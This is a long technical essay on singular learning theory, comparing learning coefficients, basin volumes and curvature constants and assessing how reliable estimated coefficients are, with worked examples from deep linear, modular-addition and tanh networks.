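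So a crossing alone isn't enough to attract the volume. The valleys also have to widen as they approach it, as they do for w₁²w₂². Skalse is right that this can fail without analyticity, but a much weaker condition guarantees it here. Suppose that K is never negative, is zero on both axes and has continuous derivatives up to fourth order. Its first derivatives then vanish on the axes too, and applying Taylor's theorem in each parameter in turn gives

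K ≤ (M/4) w₁²w₂²,

where M is the largest absolute value of the derivative of K taken twice in each parameter. Any neighbourhood of the crossing therefore has a near-optimal area of at least order √ε log(1/ε). If the rest of each valley is quadratic, it contributes only order √ε, so the crossing wins in the limit.

Skalse notes that ReLU networks don't have analytic losses, but a corner in the activation function doesn't necessarily produce a corner of this kind in the expected loss. For a single unit a·max(0, bx) and a true function of zero, the expected loss is a²b² times a constant that depends on the sign of b. If the inputs take both signs, the near-optimal region still widens towards the origin. The objection about unlimited data is harder to answer, because the shares in the table grow slowly.

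### Whether gradient descent finds the crossing

A commenter under Erdil's post saw no mechanism that would draw stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, towards crossings. For w₁²w₂² there is one, and it doesn't depend on volume. Suppose the model is y = w₁w₂x, the true y is pure noise, and g is the average of x(y − w₁w₂x) over a batch of B examples. With learning rate η, an SGD step adds ηgw₂ to w₁ and ηgw₁ to w₂, so

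w₁² − w₂² becomes (1 − η²g²)(w₁² − w₂²).

With small steps, batch noise gradually makes the two parameters closer in size while the gradient keeps their product near zero, so both move close to zero. If the inputs and noise have unit variance, g² averages about 1/B near a valley. For η = 0.01 and B = 20, w₁² − w₂² then takes about 140,000 steps to halve.

*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* reports SGD runs on two losses with the same learning rate and batch size. On (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁², SGD drifted along the optimal line towards the origin but hadn't reached it after 5,000 steps. With w₁⁴ as the last factor, SGD got stuck on the line, because every example's gradient is zero there and the batches add no noise that could move the parameters.

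The post argues that the second result conflicts with the Bayesian prediction because the origin is more degenerate than the line. In polar coordinates, however, the loss is r⁸ times the fourth power of a cosine, and both factors give an exponent of 1/4. The line has the same exponent, so the origin's only advantage is its multiplicity of 2. Even at ε = 10⁻¹², only about 46% of the good parameters in [−1, 1]² have |w₂| below 0.1. SGD does differ from the posterior here, but the posterior concentrates only weakly near the origin.

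The one-dimensional experiments are a clearer test because the minima have different exponents. When the exponents were 1/2 and 1/4, nearly all of 10,000 SGD runs ended up at the flatter minimum within 500 steps. When they were 1/4 and 1/6, the posterior again moved to the flatter minimum as data accumulated, but no SGD run that started near the less flat minimum crossed the barrier between the two.

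*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2026) gives a more general account, modelling late training as diffusion through a porous material. It finds that the local steady state, if one exists, is effectively a tempered posterior adjusted for how accessible each region is. The posterior is therefore a useful guide to SGD, but a region's volume matters only if training can reach that region. Levine still lists as an open question whether the geometry predicts what gradient descent selects.

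### Exponents, then multiplicities, then the size of ε

The smallest local coefficient determines λ for the whole model. Lin extends this rule to pairs (λ, m), ranking them first by smallest λ and then by largest m. The top-ranked pair may occur along a whole valley instead of at a single point.

The ordering applies to parameters with equal loss. With finite data, a parameter with slightly higher loss can still be preferred if its λ is lower, as Carroll explains in *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*.

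The ordering of the exponents also doesn't determine how small ε must be before the minimum with the smaller exponent holds most of the volume. If two minima have exponents that differ by Δ and equal constants, the one with the smaller exponent has ε^(−Δ) times the volume of the other. A ratio of 99 to 1 requires ε of about 10⁻⁸ when Δ = 1/4, as for w²(w − 1)⁴, and about 10⁻²⁴ when Δ = 1/12, as for exponents 1/4 and 1/6.

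In larger models, the most singular point may not hold most of the good parameters even if its exponent is much lower. *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* considers a network that computes the sum of aᵢ·tanh(bᵢx) over 128 hidden units, with a true function of zero. The parameters are optimal if every aᵢ is zero or if every bᵢ is zero. At a typical point where every aᵢ is zero, the loss is quadratic in 128 directions, so the local coefficient is 64. The post uses 64 as λ for the whole model, but the coefficient is much lower where every bᵢ is zero.

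If every bᵢ is smaller than ε^(1/6), then tanh(bᵢx) equals bᵢx up to an error of order √ε, and the network is near-optimal, up to a constant factor in ε, when the sum of aᵢbᵢ is below √ε. Keeping 128 weights this small multiplies the volume by ε^(128/6), and the condition on the sum multiplies it by another ε^(1/3). So λ is at most 128/6 + 1/3, or about 21.7. For two units, the same argument gives a bound of 2/3, which equals Watanabe's exact value.

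Allowing larger bᵢ and cancelling the first eleven terms of the tanh series lowers the bound to about 5.65. The bᵢ in that region are of order ε^(1/46), which is 0.55 at ε = 10⁻¹² and falls to 0.1 only at ε = 10⁻⁴⁶. The post's value for λ is therefore wrong, but its main point still holds. The volume gathers around the most singular parameters only at tolerances far too small to resolve with any real data set.

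## Does a smaller learning coefficient mean a larger basin?

A smaller learning coefficient means a larger basin only when the tolerance ε is small enough. In a model with many parameters, the required ε can be too small for any real data set to resolve. In the volume law V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ (for multiplicity 1), the exponent λ determines how fast the basin shrinks as ε decreases, while the constant c scales its volume at any given ε.

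### The tolerance at which two basins are equal

Suppose one basin has volume c₁ε^λ₁ and another has volume c₂ε^λ₂, with λ₁ < λ₂. The two volumes are equal at

ε* = (c₁/c₂)^(1/(λ₂−λ₁)).

The basin with the smaller λ is larger only at tolerances below ε*. If c₁ is at least as large as c₂, then ε* is at least 1, so that basin is larger at every tolerance that matters.

Now let the first basin have λ = 10 and c = 1, and the second λ = 12 and c = e⁵⁰. They are equal at ε = e⁻²⁵, or about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. At ε = 10⁻⁶, the second basin is still about five billion times larger, although its λ is higher. (A constant above 1 is possible for a prior mass because the law describes only small tolerances. Here it must fail before ε reaches about 0.016, where the formula gives a mass of 1.)

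The posterior weights parameters by e^(−nK), which multiplies each basin's constant by Γ(λ+1). With this factor, the first basin overtakes the second at about 8 × 10¹¹ data points.

The caption to a figure by Lau and colleagues reads "Lower λ(w*) means more volume". This is true by a wide margin for the two losses they draw, w₁² + w₂² and w₁²w₂⁴, whose near-optimal areas at ε = 0.01 are 0.03 and 2.1 respectively. Multiplying the second loss by 10¹² would make the first area larger for tolerances above about 3.5 × 10⁻⁴. In two dimensions, the constant in the volume formula matters only with a factor that extreme, so the figure doesn't show that the constant can give the loss with the lower λ less volume.

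*You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* argues for using the scaling of a volume rather than the volume itself. One reason it gives is that relative volumes stop depending on ε once ε is small enough. This is true for a single basin, where V(ε/2)/V(ε) tends to 2^(−λ). The ratio between the volumes of two different basins stops depending on ε only if they have the same λ and m. Otherwise, it keeps changing as ε shrinks.

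### Constants in a thousand dimensions

For a quadratic basin, the constant has an exact formula. Let K = ½(h₁u₁² + ··· + h_d u_d²), where the numbers hᵢ are the curvatures. The near-optimal region is an ellipsoid with half-widths √(2ε/hᵢ), so

c = φ · (2π)^(d/2) / (Γ(d/2 + 1) · √(h₁h₂···h_d)),

where φ is the prior density at the minimum.

Lowering the curvature in one direction by a factor of 100 makes the basin ten times wider in that direction. Doing this in 1,000 directions multiplies the volume by 10¹⁰⁰⁰ but leaves λ at d/2. To get the same increase at ε = 10⁻⁶ by changing the exponent, we would have to lower λ by 1000/6, or about 167. If we read λ as half the parameter count, that means removing about 333 parameters.

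Much smaller differences in curvature also add up over many directions. If one basin's curvature is 10% larger than another's in each of 1,000 directions, its log volume is smaller by ½ · 1000 · log 1.1, or about 48, which is close to the constant of 50 in the first example.

Lau and colleagues call the curvature constant "less significant" than the exponent, although they note that it can distinguish minima when the exponent cannot. They are right in the limit of large n, but the effect of λ grows slowly with n. One unit of λ changes the free energy by log n, which is 5.3 at n = 200, 13.8 at a million and 27.6 at a trillion. Whether λ dominates at a given n depends on how many directions differ in curvature and by how much. A commenter on *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* states that λ is the dominant factor from about n = 200, but at that n a hundredfold difference in curvature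 in three directions outweighs one unit of λ.

### Flat minima and the constant

Researchers were measuring the size of basins long before they took up λ. The usual argument was that a flat minimum, one with low curvature, tolerates imprecise weights and should therefore generalise better than a sharp one. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, put this argument in Bayesian form. Their approximation to the free energy is the loss summed over the training set, including a regularisation term, plus

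½ Σ log(Hᵢ/α).

Here Hᵢ are the curvatures of the summed loss, and α is the regularisation strength, which corresponds to the precision of a Gaussian prior. Since the summed loss grows with the data, Hᵢ is roughly n·hᵢ, and the penalty splits into

(d/2) log n + ½ Σ log(hᵢ/α).

Every minimum with d curved directions has the same first term. When Smith and Le compare such minima, they are comparing constants.

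Their main example is a logistic regression with 785 parameters, trained to tell 400 handwritten zeros from 400 handwritten ones. With weak regularisation, the model fitted both random and true labels perfectly. BIC's penalty would be (785/2) log n in both cases. The full approximation, computed from the training set alone, never ranked the model with random labels above pure guessing, but it did rank the model with true labels above guessing once the regularisation was strong enough. With true labels, its value was best at the regularisation strength that gave the lowest test loss. Constants can therefore contain useful information that a parameter count misses.

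Smith and Le also answer the rescaling objection of Dinh and colleagues. Rescaling the weights changes the model unless the prior is rescaled too, and when both are rescaled, the ratio Hᵢ/α stays the same. For the same reason, c stays the same if we measure prior mass and transform the prior along with the weights.

The approximation breaks down at singular minima. In a completely free direction, only the regulariser contributes curvature, so Hᵢ = α and the penalty is correctly zero. But a direction in which the loss rises like w⁴ also gets zero penalty, when the correct penalty is ¼ log n. *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019) notes that earlier analyses assumed isolated, non-singular minima, although most curvatures in trained networks are close to zero. It proves that for losses with a certain kind of valley, SGD lowers the sum of the curvatures.

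The model y = abx with a true slope of 1 shows how such a change affects the basin. With inputs of unit variance, K = ½(ab − 1)², and the curvature across the valley ab = 1 is a² + b². This is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), so the near-optimal strip is about seven times wider at (1, 1). When the data are noisy, SGD drifts towards the wide part of the valley by the same mechanism that moves it towards a crossing. Because λ is ½ all along the valley, this change in width could not be detected even by measuring λ perfectly.

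### When a more accurate region overtakes a simpler one

The familiar "accuracy against complexity" story applies the free-energy formula to two regions of one model. Suppose region B has a lower minimum loss than region A, by ΔL, but a higher local learning coefficient, by Δλ. With little data the posterior prefers the simpler region A, and with enough data it prefers B. Keeping only the two leading terms, the change happens when

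n·ΔL = Δλ · log n.

For ΔL = 0.001 and Δλ = 5, this gives n ≈ 54,500. Then n·ΔL is 54.5, so the likelihood of the best parameter in B is typically about 5 × 10²³ times that of the best parameter in A. Region A still holds half the posterior because the volume of parameters close to its own optimum is larger by the same factor.

*You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* compares this change to a falling sea. The tolerance is the water level, which drops as data accumulate, and the simpler solution vanishes when the level reaches it. If the level is 1/n, the solution would vanish at n = 1,000, about 50 times too early. The prediction is early because the posterior still gives weight to a large region just above the waterline, while a sharp cutoff gives it none.

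The two-term story also leaves out the constants. If B has a constant in its free energy that is higher by 50, the equation becomes

n·ΔL = Δλ · log n + 50,

and the crossing moves to about 108,000. If the constant favours B by 50 instead, there is no crossing. The formula then prefers B at every sample size, although B has the higher λ.

The calculation also leaves out sampling noise, because it uses expected losses, while the posterior depends on losses on the training set. If B can reproduce the true distribution, the difference n·ΔL at the crossing has a standard deviation of about √(2 · 54.5), or 10. The crossing might come at around 43,000 data points for one data set and around 66,000 for another. Around the crossing, B's share of the posterior rises fairly abruptly, from 10% to 90% over about 5,000 data points.

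People usually leave out the constants in singular models because nobody knows how to calculate them. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) says the bounded remainder, which contains these constants, is generally very difficult to estimate. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) points out that terms of order n, log n, log log n and 1 can all compete.

If the two regions have equal losses, λ and the constants determine which one the posterior favours at a given n. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) uses the term "Type-B" transition for the case where, as n grows, the posterior moves to a region with a lower λ but higher lower-order terms. The move happens at n = e^(Δc/Δλ), where Δc and Δλ are the differences in the constants and in λ. For Δc = 50 and Δλ = 5, this is about 22,000. The move from λ = 12 to λ = 10 in the first example is also of this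 type.

### Pentagons and hexagons

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tested the competition in a network small enough to analyse. The network compresses six features into two numbers and reconstructs them. It represents each feature by an arrow in the plane, and at many critical points the arrows form a regular polygon. A hexagon represents all six features, while a pentagon drops one, which gives a higher loss but leaves more parameters free, with λ = 7 instead of 8.5.

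Chen and colleagues kept one of the constant terms, the contribution of the prior. Their prior is a standard normal distribution, and the hexagon's weights are larger than the pentagon's, so the hexagon has lower prior density. The table compares the crossings with and without the constants. The last row shows a transition from a square arrangement to the pentagon. Chen and colleagues estimated the square's λ by sampling.

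| Transition | ΔL | Δλ | Constant | n without constant | n with constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.001 | 5 | 50 | 54,500 | 108,000 |
| Pentagon to hexagon | 0.02055 | 1.5 | 2.75 | 445 | 601 |
| Square to pentagon | 0.03543 | 2 | 1.62 | 327 | 380 |

They then sampled the posterior at various values of n, with ten data sets for each, and saw the hexagon replace the pentagon between n = 600 and n = 700. The prediction with the constant is close to this, and the one without it is clearly too low.

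This agreement is encouraging, but there are two reasons for caution. First, Chen and colleagues describe the constants as "not well-understood" and leave out curvature because they assume that the prior contributes most to them. Second, the likelihood they print has half the squared error in its exponent, while the losses in the table are the full squared error. If the sampler used the likelihood as printed, the formula would put the crossing near 1,300.

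They never saw SGD move from the pentagon to the hexagon. In the transitions SGD did make, the loss fell and the estimated λ rose, a pattern they call "opposing staircases". Levine uses the same name for the open problem about gradient descent.

### Measuring a volume directly

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measure the size of a neighbourhood instead of its exponent. They estimate the probability that weights drawn at random from the initialisation distribution would give a network that behaves almost identically to a particular trained network, the anchor. "Almost identically" means that the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two networks' outputs on a held-out set of inputs is below 0.01 nats.

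To estimate this probability, they pick a random direction in parameter space and search for the distance r at which the divergence reaches the cutoff. In d dimensions, the ordinary volume of the neighbourhood is the volume of a unit ball times the average of r^d over all directions. The method counts only parameters that a straight line from the anchor can reach without leaving the neighbourhood. They weight the points along each line by the initialisation density to get a probability rather than a volume. This weighting also keeps the result finite when some direction has no effect on the network's behaviour.

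The average is hard to estimate because a few very long directions dominate it. Suppose a basin has 2,000 directions of equal curvature, and we reduce the curvature of 1,000 of them a hundredfold. The true volume rises by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A typical random line mixes steep and flat directions and becomes only 1.41 times longer, so an estimate based on such lines rises by a factor of only about 10²⁹⁷. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem by sampling flatter directions more often, using gradient statistics that the Adam optimiser already stores. Their estimates should still be treated as lower bounds, because large underestimates are normal and large overestimates are extremely unlikely.

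They applied the method to three networks:

- a 4,810-parameter network that classifies handwritten digits
- a 3.4-million-parameter image classifier, ConvNeXt Atto, trained on the CIFAR-10 images
- Pythia 31M, a small language model

For Pythia, the estimated probability is one in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸). This is about 39 bits per parameter, more than the 32 bits of a standard floating-point number. Either the estimate is far too low, or training has moved many weights far into the tails of the initial distribution.

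They also trained a "poisoned" version of the image classifier, adding a loss term that rewarded bad predictions on a separate set of images. This version still fitted the ordinary training data but generalised worse, and its final neighbourhood was smaller than the normal network's. Its neighbourhood had been the larger one for much of training. It became the smaller one at around 30,000 steps, when the losses on the validation and poison images also moved far apart. The difference in size was visible even when they measured the divergence on clean training images, on which the two networks behaved alike.

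### The constant term and the log n term

Scherlis and Belrose describe their method as measuring the constant term of the free energy, where the learning coefficient measures the log n term. The volume law shows what they mean:

−log V(ε) = −log c + λ log(1/ε).

The learning coefficient is the slope of this line against log(1/ε), and a local volume gives its height at one cutoff. The height includes both terms, but for Pythia the constant makes up most of it. Since λ can't exceed d/2, the factor ε^λ at ε = 0.01 accounts for at most 31 million of the 360 million zeros, and the rest must come from the constant.

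The constant in the free energy also includes the factor Γ(λ+1). If λ were d/2 for Pythia, this factor would be about 10^105,000,000. It cancels when we compare two networks with the same λ.

They also varied the cutoff ε. Over a wide range, the volumes of Pythia and the image classifier shrank roughly like ε^(d/2), as they would for a regular model, even though sampling-based estimates of λ are well below d/2. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the divergence may be less singular than the training loss, or that the Gaussian measure cuts off the flat directions.

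The method itself may also be responsible. For the loss w₁² on a square, the area where the loss is within ε of its minimum is proportional to √ε, so the true exponent is ½. Along any line that isn't exactly parallel to the valley, the distance r to the edge of that area is also proportional to √ε once ε is small. The average of r² over a fixed set of such lines is therefore proportional to ε, which gives an estimated exponent of 1. In millions of dimensions, random lines almost never run along a valley, so the method could give an estimate of d/2 even for a very singular network.

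### Small neighbourhoods that generalise well

A network with a smaller neighbourhood can still generalise better, despite the finding about poisoned networks. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, used an earlier version of the random-direction method, with the training loss in place of the divergence. They too found that poisoned networks had smaller basins, in some cases after adding only 3% of wrongly labelled data. They then compared a network trained on 60 handwritten digits with one trained on all 60,000. Both fit the 60 digits. The network trained on all 60,000 has the smaller basin when the loss is measured on those 60, but its test accuracy is about 98%, compared with about 68% for the other.

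Fan and colleagues think gradient descent misses the better network on the small data set because that network's basin is very small. Adding data shrinks the basins of the poor solutions faster, until the better network's basin is the largest. They measured every volume at a fixed loss threshold, usually 0.1, so the basins shrink because the loss function changes, not because of the ε^λ law. They also note that many small basins can have more total volume than one large one. A thousand identical basins together have the same λ as one of them, but the constant multiplying ε^λ is a thousand times larger.

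Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, avoid the problem of separate basins by estimating the total volume. They use networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, so volume is a count of networks and there is no exponent. Among the networks that classify every training image correctly, they estimate how many reach each level of test accuracy. With their basic network and 30 handwritten training digits, the most common test accuracy was 28.5%, while gradient descent reached 58.7%. With 600 digits, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. Volume alone therefore predicted the result of training poorly with 30 digits and better with 600, but even with 600, gradient descent found networks with test accuracy well above the typical level.

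## What does a measured learning coefficient tell us at realistic amounts of data?

A measured coefficient, λ̂, is the slope of the free energy at one scale, which depends on the sample size and the sampling temperature. It equals the learning coefficient λ only if the slope has already settled at that scale. Deep linear networks appear to meet this condition, but a network of 128 tanh units probably doesn't with any amount of data anyone could collect.

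### The estimator is a derivative

Lau and colleagues estimate the local coefficient at a trained parameter w* with

λ̂ = nβ · (average of L_n(w) over sampled parameters − L_n(w*)).

The sampler draws parameters w with probability proportional to exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²). The γ term keeps the draws near w*, and β is an inverse temperature, set to 1/log n. To handle large data sets, the sampler takes gradient steps on small batches and adds random noise to each step.

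Now replace the empirical loss by the expected loss, leave out γ, and write t for nβ. The integral Z(t) = ∫ e^(−tK(w)) φ(w) dw is the one that linked the volume to the free energy. Differentiating −log Z(t) with respect to t gives the average of K under the weights e^(−tK). Multiplying by t gives

t · (average of K) = −d log Z(t) / d log t.

The left side is λ̂, and the right side is the slope of the free energy against log t. Because Z(t) is computed from the volume V, this slope is also a weighted average of the local slopes of log V against log ε, with most of the weight at tolerances ε near λ̂/t.

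That tolerance can be fairly coarse. If λ̂ is 1,000 and n is a million, the sampled parameters have losses about 0.014 above the minimum. A larger λ̂ at the same n makes the tolerance coarser.

If V(ε) were exactly cε^λ, the slope would be λ at every t. For w₁²w₂², which has λ = 0.5 and multiplicity 2, the slope is only about 0.41 at t = 10,000.

With real data, lowering β reduces the effect of sampling noise. If the baseline is the loss at the true optimum w₀, the average of λ̂ over data sets is about λ − βν, where ν is the singular fluctuation. For n = 1,000,000, β is 0.072, so the noise lowers the average estimate by about 0.07ν. Lau and colleagues instead use the loss at the trained parameter as the baseline, and worried that this uses the data twice. In a regular model whose loss is exactly quadratic, this choice helps because the lower baseline cancels the bias, making λ̂ exactly d/2.

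In physics terms, λ̂ is average energy divided by temperature, with K as the energy and 1/t as the temperature. Furman and Lau describe λ as a heat capacity, which is the derivative of energy with respect to temperature. The ratio and the derivative agree when energy is proportional to temperature, as it is once the slope has settled.

### Curvatures below the cutoff

The localising term also affects the answer. In a direction where the loss is ½hu², the sampled u has variance 1/(th + γ), so this direction contributes

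½ · h / (h + γ/t)

to λ̂. A curvature h far above γ/t counts as half, as it should, and one far below γ/t counts as almost nothing. With γ = 1 and n = 1,000,000, the cutoff γ/t is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵.

For a quadratic loss, 2λ̂ is therefore the sum of h/(h + γ/t) over all directions. This sum is David MacKay's effective dimension, an older measure that depends on a cutoff by definition. In *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, Muta and Imaizumi (2026) discuss it alongside the Hessian's rank and prove that the rank is at most 2λ.

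They also measured λ̂ in small networks with GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, at parameters chosen to give an output of zero. The Hessian's eigenvalues fell gradually, so its rank was hard to determine, and 2λ̂ was roughly an upper bound on the number of large eigenvalues. The cutoff in the formula is about 0.007 with 1,024 inputs and γ = 1, so we would expect roughly this result.

Muta and Imaizumi suggest that 2λ can help decide which eigenvalues to treat as zero, but their theorem doesn't support using the estimate 2λ̂ this way. For a quadratic loss with r positive curvatures, 2λ equals r, but 2λ̂ is always below r, and far below it if many curvatures are tiny. Their results for ReLU networks, which don't meet the theorem's assumptions, didn't clearly support the bound.

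### A tiny term can double λ

Let K(w) = w⁴ + 0.001w². Near zero the quadratic term is larger, so λ is 1/2. Without it, λ would be 1/4. The table shows the local slope of log V, λ̂ computed with the expected loss at t = 1/ε, and the width of the near-optimal interval as a fraction of its width for w⁴ alone.

| Tolerance ε | Slope of log V | λ̂ at t = 1/ε | Width relative to w⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
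| 10⁻² | 0.25 | 0.25 | 99.8% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.26 | 0.27 | 98% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.36 | 0.37 | 79% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.50 | 0.49 | 31% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10% |

The two terms are equal when w² = 0.001, where each contributes 10⁻⁶ to the loss. The extra term doubles λ, but it hardly changes the volume at tolerances well above 10⁻⁶. With β = 1/log n, reaching t = 10⁶ takes about 17 million data points, and even then λ̂ is well below 1/2.

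Comparisons between minima can reverse for the same reason. The loss w₁⁶ + w₂⁶ has λ = 1/3 and gives λ̂ = 1/3 at every t, apart from boundary effects. It looks more complex than w⁴ + 0.001w² at t = 100 but simpler at t = 10¹⁰. A ranking of networks by λ̂ is therefore established only for the temperature at which λ̂ was measured.

Dmitry Vaintrob's *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that this is a general problem in networks with many parameters. In the worst case, a singular approximation to the loss is guaranteed to predict the limit only if its precision is exponential in some power of the number of parameters. Vaintrob concedes that such worst-case guarantees are often much too pessimistic. We need models with known coefficients to find out whether the problem matters in practice.

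### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices, with no nonlinearity between them. It computes a linear map, but many sets of matrices give the same map. Miki Aoyagi derived an exact formula for λ in these networks. For example, a network with 3 inputs, 2 hidden units and 10 outputs has 26 parameters. If the true map has rank 1, the formula gives λ = 7, compared with d/2 = 13.

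Furman and Lau generated random networks of this kind with up to 100 million parameters. They drew the true weights from a standard normal distribution and reduced the rank of about half the matrices at random. The estimates closely followed the exact values across several orders of magnitude. The agreement also held when they measured λ̂ at a minimum found by SGD instead of at the true parameter.

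This is the best evidence that the estimator works at scale, but Aoyagi's formula gives the coefficient of the whole model, while λ̂ estimates the local coefficient at one optimum. Furman and Lau expected the two coefficients to be close but weren't certain. The two can differ. In the 26-parameter example, Muta and Imaizumi calculate local coefficients of 7, 10.5 and 7 at three optimal parameters.

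Deep linear networks are probably also an easy case. When the weights are of ordinary size, moving them in most directions either changes the map noticeably or doesn't change it at all, so few curvatures lie near the cutoff. The two-parameter networks of Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues have flatter losses, and the sampler's estimate for the deepest of them was far too low.

For nonlinear networks, Furman and Lau could compare only one sampler with another. They used a ReLU network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of 20 units and ten outputs, and between 100 and 100,000 data points. The small-batch sampler gave almost exactly the same estimates as a slower one that uses all the data at every step. This supports using the small-batch sampler, but both sets of estimates could be equally far from λ.

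They also rescaled the weights of a ReLU network over eight orders of magnitude without changing its function, and λ̂ stayed the same up to sampling error. For this, they had to adjust the sampler's step size by hand for each group of weights to match the rescaling. They note that this isn't possible in practice, where the sampler has to learn the adjustment.

The step size matters even without rescaling. If the steps are too small or the run is too short, the sampler doesn't reach its steady state and λ̂ comes out too low. If the steps are too large, numerical errors push it too high. Furman and Lau recommend a step size at which a standard accuracy check would accept 90% to 95% of the steps. Their advice for reaching that range is backwards, since a low acceptance rate calls for smaller steps, not larger ones.

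Lau and colleagues say they can't calibrate their estimates for ResNet18, an image classifier, because nobody knows the true values. They recommend comparing networks that differ in only one training setting.

### Quadratic networks and modular addition

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* derives closed formulas for networks whose hidden units square their inputs. The task is to add two numbers modulo a prime p. Each number enters the network as a list of p digits, with a single 1 marking its value. For a trained network with H hidden units that generalises, the predicted coefficient is

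λ = H(3p − 1)/2.

Each hidden unit has 2p incoming weights and p outgoing ones. The formula counts all of them except one direction per unit, along which the incoming and outgoing weights can be rescaled without changing the output. For p = 53 and H = 1,024, it gives 80,896, only slightly less than 81,408, which is half the parameter count.

The experiments confirmed that λ̂ grows linearly with p and with H, but didn't test the value itself. The sampler used t = 30 for every network, and the paper treats the absolute size of λ̂ as known only up to a factor that depends on the estimator. At t = 30, a λ̂ of 80,896 would mean an average sampled loss about 2,700 above the minimum, whereas a network that always outputs zero has a squared error of 1 per example.

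The formula also can't be right for a network this wide on this task. With p = 53 there are 2,809 possible inputs and 53 outputs, so the loss depends on only 148,877 numbers, and the rank of the Hessian can't exceed that. At the optima the formula covers, λ is half the rank, so it is at most about 74,400. The measured networks were trained on only 40% of the inputs, which lowers the maximum to about 29,800 for the loss on those inputs. A network reaches that maximum with around 380 hidden units.

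The formula overcounts because it includes changes in the network's quadratic functions that don't affect the output on any valid input. Even in narrower networks, each unit has a second free direction, since adding a constant to the weights for the first number and subtracting it from those for the second leaves the output unchanged. The correct factor is then at most 3p − 2, which differs from the formula's by less than 1% for p = 53.

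Linear growth with width is also weak evidence for the geometric explanation. Vaintrob describes a competing theory of modular addition from statistical physics, in which each unit's weights behave like independent draws from a fixed distribution. Its leading prediction is that each unit contributes a fixed amount to the free energy. This amount is an integral over the distribution and needn't be rational. In such a theory, λ̂ would also grow in proportion to the width.

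### A tanh network that learns zero

Vaintrob's *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* examines how much data λ̂ needs to reach its limit. It uses the earlier network of 128 tanh units with a true function of zero, whose loss is exactly singular, which avoids the fragility of the limit. The network's output f(x) is the sum of aᵢ·tanh(bᵢx) over the units, and its inputs are standard normal.

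The argument splits f into Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another when x is normal. If c_k is the coefficient of the k-th normalised polynomial, the average of f(x)² is the sum of the c_k². Only odd k appear, because tanh is an odd function. Vaintrob calls these components modes.

When the weights bᵢ lie between −1 and 1, the squares c_k² shrink roughly like e^(−π√k), because the poles of tanh nearest to zero in the complex plane are at a distance of π/2. This expression is 8 × 10⁻⁵ at k = 9, 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ at k = 25 and 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ at k = 99.

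A mode whose square is well below 1/n has almost no effect on the posterior. The modes that matter are therefore roughly the odd ones with

k < (log n / π)².

There are about 10 of them at n = 10⁶ and 39 at n = 10¹². For fixed weights bᵢ, the loss is quadratic in the aᵢ, so each mode contributes at most ½ to λ̂. This limits λ̂ to roughly 5 at n = 10⁶ and 19 at n = 10¹². (The sampler sees the data through t, so a real measurement would need somewhat larger n.)

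Vaintrob also conjectures that λ̂ is proportional to this limit, so that it grows like (log n)². A sampling experiment agreed with the conjecture, although Vaintrob warns that sampling at low temperatures is unreliable. If λ̂ grows like (log n)², integrating it over log n gives a free energy that grows like (log n)³. Multiplying λ̂ by log n would then overestimate the free energy by a factor of three.

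The post took the true coefficient to be 64. Each mode contributes ½, so reaching 64 would take 128 odd modes, up to k = 255. By the decay law above, that requires n of about 6 × 10²¹. Vaintrob concluded that the singularity's own exponent can't be observed at any realistic amount of data.

### The coefficient is about 5.65

The earlier volume argument shows that λ is at most about 5.65, not 64. A reader of the post also derived a much lower upper bound. Watanabe wrote to Vaintrob with the same correction, and Vaintrob accepted it.

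*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* gives a rule for calculating the right value of λ. We add the exponents in the power series of tanh, which are 1, 3, 5 and so on, starting with the smallest, until the total reaches the number of incoming weights, here 128. If the last exponent would take the total past 128, we count only the fraction of it that fits. The number of exponents added, including that fraction, is 2λ.

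The first eleven items cost 1 + 3 + ··· + 21 = 121. The remaining 7 buys 7/23 of the next item, so

2λ = 11 + 7/23, or λ ≈ 5.65.

For H units, if i is the largest whole number with i² ≤ H, the rule becomes

λ = (H + i² + i)/(4i + 2).

With two units this gives 2/3, Watanabe's exact value from 1999. In general the rule gives only an upper bound, but for networks with one input it matches the exact coefficient Aoyagi had already found. The paper assumes bounded inputs, while Vaintrob's are normally distributed, so applying the rule here goes slightly beyond the theorem.

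The learning coefficient λ grows like √H/2, where H is the number of hidden units, so a network needs 16,384 hidden units before λ reaches 64. The correction also removes most of the contrast in the original argument, because at a million data points the limit on λ̂ from counting modes is about 5, close to the true λ of 5.65.

Despite that closeness, the network may not have reached its limit. In the region that determines λ, the weights bᵢ fall to 0.1 only when n reaches about 10⁴⁶. Until these weights are small, tanh doesn't behave like the first few terms of its power series, and the exponents in the rule don't describe the volume. λ̂ could therefore rise above 5.65 and fall back much later.

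So Vaintrob's main claim survives in a weaker form. For H units, the relevant weights are of order n^(−1/(4i+2)), where i is the integer part of √H, so bringing them down to 0.1 takes n = 10^(4i+2). The required n grows exponentially in the square root of the width rather than the width itself, but for 1,000 units it is still 10¹²⁶.

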